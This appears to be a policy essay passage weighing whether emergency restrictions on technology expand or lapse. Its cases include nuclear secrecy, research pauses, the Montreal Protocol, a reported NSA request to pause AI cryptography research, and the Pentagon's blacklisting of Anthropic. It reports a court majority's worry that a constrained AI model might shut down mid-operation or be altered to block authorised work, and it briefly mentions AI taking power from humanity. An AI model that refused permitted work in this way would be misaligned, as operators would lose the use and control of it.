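The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 went furthest, making nuclear technology a government monopoly before a private industry existed. Congress opened reactors to private companies in 1954, partly because it feared that other countries would take the lead in nuclear power. The secrecy rules stayed, and the government used them in 1979 to try to stop *The Progressive* from publishing an article on hydrogen bomb design. These rules had not clearly outlived their purpose, because other countries still wanted hydrogen bombs.

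Officials did use secrecy under the Act to protect their own agency rather than the bomb. Doctors working for the wartime bomb project had injected hospital patients with plutonium. In April 1947, an official of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the monopoly, told staff to withhold documents on human experiments that might upset the public or lead to lawsuits.

In the late 1970s, the nuclear secrecy rules nearly spread to academic research on codes. Bobby Inman, who ran the NSA, warned that this research could harm national security, and his agency wanted similar legal powers over it. Congress never granted them. In 1981 a panel of academics and officials recommended that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publication.

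The pause on recombinant DNA research began in July 1974, when the biologist Paul Berg and ten colleagues wrote a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new toxins, resistance to antibiotics, or genes from animal viruses. They feared, among other things, that the altered bacteria might spread cancer. The following February, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health turned these into guidelines for the research it funded, and relaxed them from the end of the 1970s as the feared dangers failed to appear. In one test, researchers put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice, which hardly ever became infected.

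This is the most encouraging case for people who want a pause in AI, because scientists stopped their work over a hypothetical catastrophe and resumed it once they had evidence. But they could test the danger on mice, while nobody can safely test whether an AI would take power from humanity.

In October 2014, the White House announced a pause on gain-of-function research expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses spread more easily or cause worse disease in mammals. About 20 projects stopped, and officials later let roughly half of them resume. The pause ended in December 2017, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered another, which covered many more kinds of germ. This could be a sign that restrictions tend to expand. It may also be that his administration thought the danger was greater than officials had believed in 2014, since Covid-19 had happened in the meantime and many people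 in the administration believed it had started in a laboratory.

The Montreal Protocol expanded the most. Governments first agreed to halve production of CFCs, then used in refrigerators and spray cans, and within five years they had agreed to end it in rich countries by 1996. In 2016 they extended the treaty to a different danger by adding HFCs, chemicals that barely affect the ozone layer but warm the climate. Governments made this change openly, however, and each chose whether to ratify it. The US Senate approved it in 2022 by 69 votes to 27. It also helped that chemical companies could sell replacements. DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs and went on to sell the substitutes, whereas an AI company barred from automating its research has no obvious alternative.

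None of the four restrictions led to a similar one on an unrelated technology. But even if restrictions spread in half of all cases, there would be about a 6 percent chance of finding no spread in four random cases. Four cases are therefore too few to rule out a rate that high, and these weren't picked at random. They are famous, mostly American, and common in debates about AI. A critic could instead choose the national emergency that President Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in November 1979, which presidents were still renewing more than 40 years later. Together, the five cases show that such restrictions sometimes end, but not always.

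### The request to pause research on codes

On 3 December 2026 the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) says the agency also wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated closely with it. The report relied on unnamed sources. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also describes a request to pause, and says it was unclear whether all the companies had complied. The agency has since disputed such reports (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

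The cause of the alarm is less in doubt. In a joint statement on 5 December, published by Anthropic (2026), the two companies reported that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

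The statement cited Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on cryptography. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) supports caution about publishing discoveries, because defenders need time to repair their systems. She opposes slowing down discovery itself, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a handful of laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but cryptographers without such a stake have long held that a code becomes trustworthy by surviving attacks.

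Whether she is right about the pause depends partly on how an enemy would learn of the weaknesses. If Chinese researchers are about to find them independently, an American pause only leaves defenders less prepared. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China would steal the work. If they are right, a pause would leave less to steal, but better security might reduce that risk without stopping the research.

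The request is poor evidence that governments will act on any imaginable worst case, because the companies had found real flaws. It raises more concern about the first prediction, because outsiders can't check whether the request ever ends if officials made it informally and published no terms or end date. VandeHei writes that the NSA occasionally slows unreleased models, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime", though he approves of how officials handled the encryption problem.

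Secret findings could also be misused, since the NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones and could exploit a weakness that few people know about. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026) complains that this knowledge is becoming the private property of two laboratories and a few officials. It also notes that the NSA's own notice called the discoveries a significant threat, while a joint statement with two other agencies the same day found no immediate and widespread threat. Both could be true, but outsiders cannot check while the findings are secret. Still, the NSA publicly urged a faster move to safer encryption, which an agency would not do if it mainly wanted to exploit the flaws.

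### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic's dispute with the US defence department is a better test of the third prediction. The government used security powers against Anthropic because the company kept limits on how people could use its AI.

The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude models in connection with military operations in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic's terms prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that he gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept this term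 and that the company refused on 26 February.

The government's response went beyond ending a contract. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Trump and Hegseth labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk and told every federal agency to stop using its products permanently. They also banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. Anthropic says the label has cost it billions of dollars.

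Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and the courts disagreed. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin wrote that the record justifying the government's actions was "slim". *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August she found that the designation was unlawful retaliation. She also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors.

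The appeals court in Washington was more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April it refused to suspend the other designation while the case continued. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes the judges weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the military's need for AI during a conflict. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority rejected the claim of retaliation and worried that an overly constrained model might shut down mid-operation. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the majority also thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter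 Claude to block work the department considered authorised.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he skipped the required notice (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November (Krumins and Ligon, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has overturned three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

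The America First Policy Institute, which defends the government, makes a serious argument that a company may decline the military's business but can't build its product into military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". That is a good reason for the department to replace Claude with another model, but it doesn't justify stopping an army boot supplier from using Claude in its accounts department. The two rulings roughly follow this distinction. For now, the Pentagon may remove Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it, but Lin has blocked the wider punishment.

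The case supports the third prediction, though less firmly than if the courts agreed. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) argues from the congressional record that legislators had different threats in mind when they wrote the 2018 law that the appeals court applied. They passed it when Washington was worried about Russian antivirus software and Chinese telecoms equipment.

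An AI safety law could invite similar pressure. A Secretary of Commerce who wanted a developer to drop its limits on surveillance might hint that the developer's next model looked dangerous. Under the July FRONTIER text, the Secretary would at least have to defend that claim in writing and at a hearing. Under a licensing regime like the MONITOR Act's, officials could apply pressure more quietly by taking a long time to approve the model.

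Writers at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, consider limits on the government as urgent as limits on AI companies. After the June export order against Anthropic, *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* (Frazier, 2026) said that the country again faced the question of how to restrain arbitrary power. In October, *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londono, 2026) argued that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and that this endangers constitutionally protected speech.

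The Anthropic case mostly supports this. Some limits exist, since Lin enforced them, but the company could not have known in February which ones would hold. Supporters of AI restrictions can accept this point and still favor restrictions. Congress could bar a regulator from considering a company's public statements or its refusal of a government contract, and let the company go to court if the regulator does so. Such a rule would not reduce safety.

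### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom extends the reasoning behind the second prediction by comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. The balls can't be put back, because people don't know how to uninvent a technology. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

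The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three parts:

- Governments have limited ability to stop individuals and small groups from doing things that are strongly disapproved of.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems.
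- People have a wide range of motives, and some of them would cause destruction even at great cost to themselves.

Devastation here means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a halving of world output for more than a decade.

One of Bostrom's examples is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear weapon at home from ordinary materials. If one person in a million would use it, a world of eight billion would have 8,000 such people, and eight would still succeed if the police stopped 99.9 percent of them. Because ordinary policing would not be enough, Bostrom describes a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a necklace with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious behaviour, and officers check what it finds. He estimates that this would cost less than 1 percent of world output.

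Bostrom claims only that the hypothesis would give people some reason to favour much stronger policing and global governance, and that other reasons could outweigh that reason. He warns that such powers could produce or entrench tyranny, and he does not recommend building the panopticon now.

That warning is also the most important objection. A government that could see everything could also prevent its own removal, which could make a dictatorship permanent. In a 2008 essay, the economist Bryan Caplan estimated a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within the next thousand years and last at least a thousand. He worried that fear of other catastrophes would lead people to create a world government. His figure is as much a guess as any forecast of extinction, but anyone who takes those forecasts seriously can't dismiss his.

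Another objection is that the urn may contain no black ball. If each of the next thousand major inventions had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a black ball, the chance of drawing at least one would be 63 percent. If the chance were 1 in a million each, it would be only 0.1 percent. The history of invention is weak evidence for choosing between these figures, because people would probably have survived so far under either. The metaphor of drawing one ball at a time also makes it easy to forget that new technologies can protect people, as vaccines do.

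A government can also often control a scarce ingredient without watching everybody. Home-made nuclear weapons are impossible mainly because enriched uranium is hard to produce, so inspectors monitor uranium plants rather than private homes. Frontier AI currently has a similar bottleneck because training a model takes a huge data centre. Only a few companies can pay for one, so a pacing rule for those companies requires no surveillance of the public.

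Once a company publishes a dangerous model's weights, the bottleneck disappears, and a government that wants to prevent misuse has to watch everyone with enough hardware to run the model. Supporters of early limits on a few companies can therefore argue that those limits would keep the panopticon unnecessary. This argument holds only while training remains expensive. If better methods let a small group train such a model on ordinary computers, a government committed to preventing every catastrophe would have to either give up or watch everyone. A legislature that restricts AI companies now could reduce the danger of such surveillance by stating in the same law that it gives no authority to monitor private individuals.

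### The precedent of letting companies proceed

People also learn from what a government allows. In October 1924, five workers at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey died after exposure to tetraethyl lead, a new petrol additive. Its makers suspended sales the next spring while a committee for the US Surgeon General investigated. In January 1926 the committee found no good grounds for a ban but recommended further research because damage might take years to appear. The government did not fund that research, and for about 40 years most studies were the industry's own. Robert Kehoe, the scientist who led much of that work, held that critics had to prove harm before anyone restricted the product. The United States did not fully ban leaded petrol for road vehicles until 1996.

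The committee did not mean to settle the matter for 70 years, but its decision put the burden of proof on those who wanted to restrict lead, and by the time evidence of harm accumulated, cars and refineries depended on it. Permission can therefore be hard to reverse too. If a government lets AI companies release models that may carry a serious risk, the companies gain customers and investors who will lose money from any later restriction, and they may gain a stronger claim to compensation. The next official who wants to stop a release will also face the argument that the government has already accepted the same risk.

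Like the other examples, leaded petrol is a selected case. Most products that governments allow turn out to be reasonably safe, and few people write histories of them. The case also shows that a government can withdraw permission for a harmful product, though millions of children had absorbed lead by then. Being able to reverse a decision later is little comfort if the danger is extinction.

### Which safeguards have worked?

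Supporters of AI restrictions usually promise that a law, the courts and an expiry date will limit the powers. Each of these safeguards had a mixed record in the earlier cases.

A statute gives officials a clearer mandate than a decree, but it doesn't make a restriction shorter. The Atomic Energy Act's secrecy rules are still in force, while the two research pauses, which had no statute of their own, ended after seven months and three years. However, a president can bring back a decree as easily as end it, and Trump brought back a pause on gain-of-function research in 2025. A company might reasonably prefer a statute with narrow powers to a series of unpredictable pauses, though it would still need to read the definitions carefully, because the 2018 supply chain law was also a statute.

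Courts have ruled quickly when the question was whether the president had any authority to act, as in the steel mills case. They have been less reliable when officials said that national security was at stake. The judge in the *Progressive* case believed the government's warning, and the appeals judges in Washington mostly deferred to the Pentagon. Review can also be too slow. Anthropic waited about six months for Lin's final ruling, longer than an AI company's usual lead over its rivals, although she had already ruled in its favour in March. A deadline for the hearing may therefore matter as much as the right to one. A developer that received only a private request may have nothing to challenge.

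How well an expiry date limits an emergency power depends on who can renew it. Under a 1976 law, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president, who holds the emergency powers, renews it. Presidents have kept the Iran emergency in force this way. The FRONTIER Act's 90-day orders have a similar flaw because the Secretary of Commerce would decide on each renewal, although a company could challenge it in court. Congress could require its own vote after, say, the second renewal. The recombinant DNA pause had no formal expiry date, but the scientists who called for it also called for the meeting that ended it.

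The Montreal Protocol also makes adding a new chemical much harder than tightening the limits on those already covered, a safeguard that AI laws could copy. Governments review the science at least every four years, and a large majority of them can tighten existing limits for every member. Adding a chemical binds only the governments that ratify the change. A law on frontier AI could similarly let the regulator tighten the rules for dangers that Congress had listed, such as help with biological weapons, but let only Congress add a new danger or a different technology to the list.
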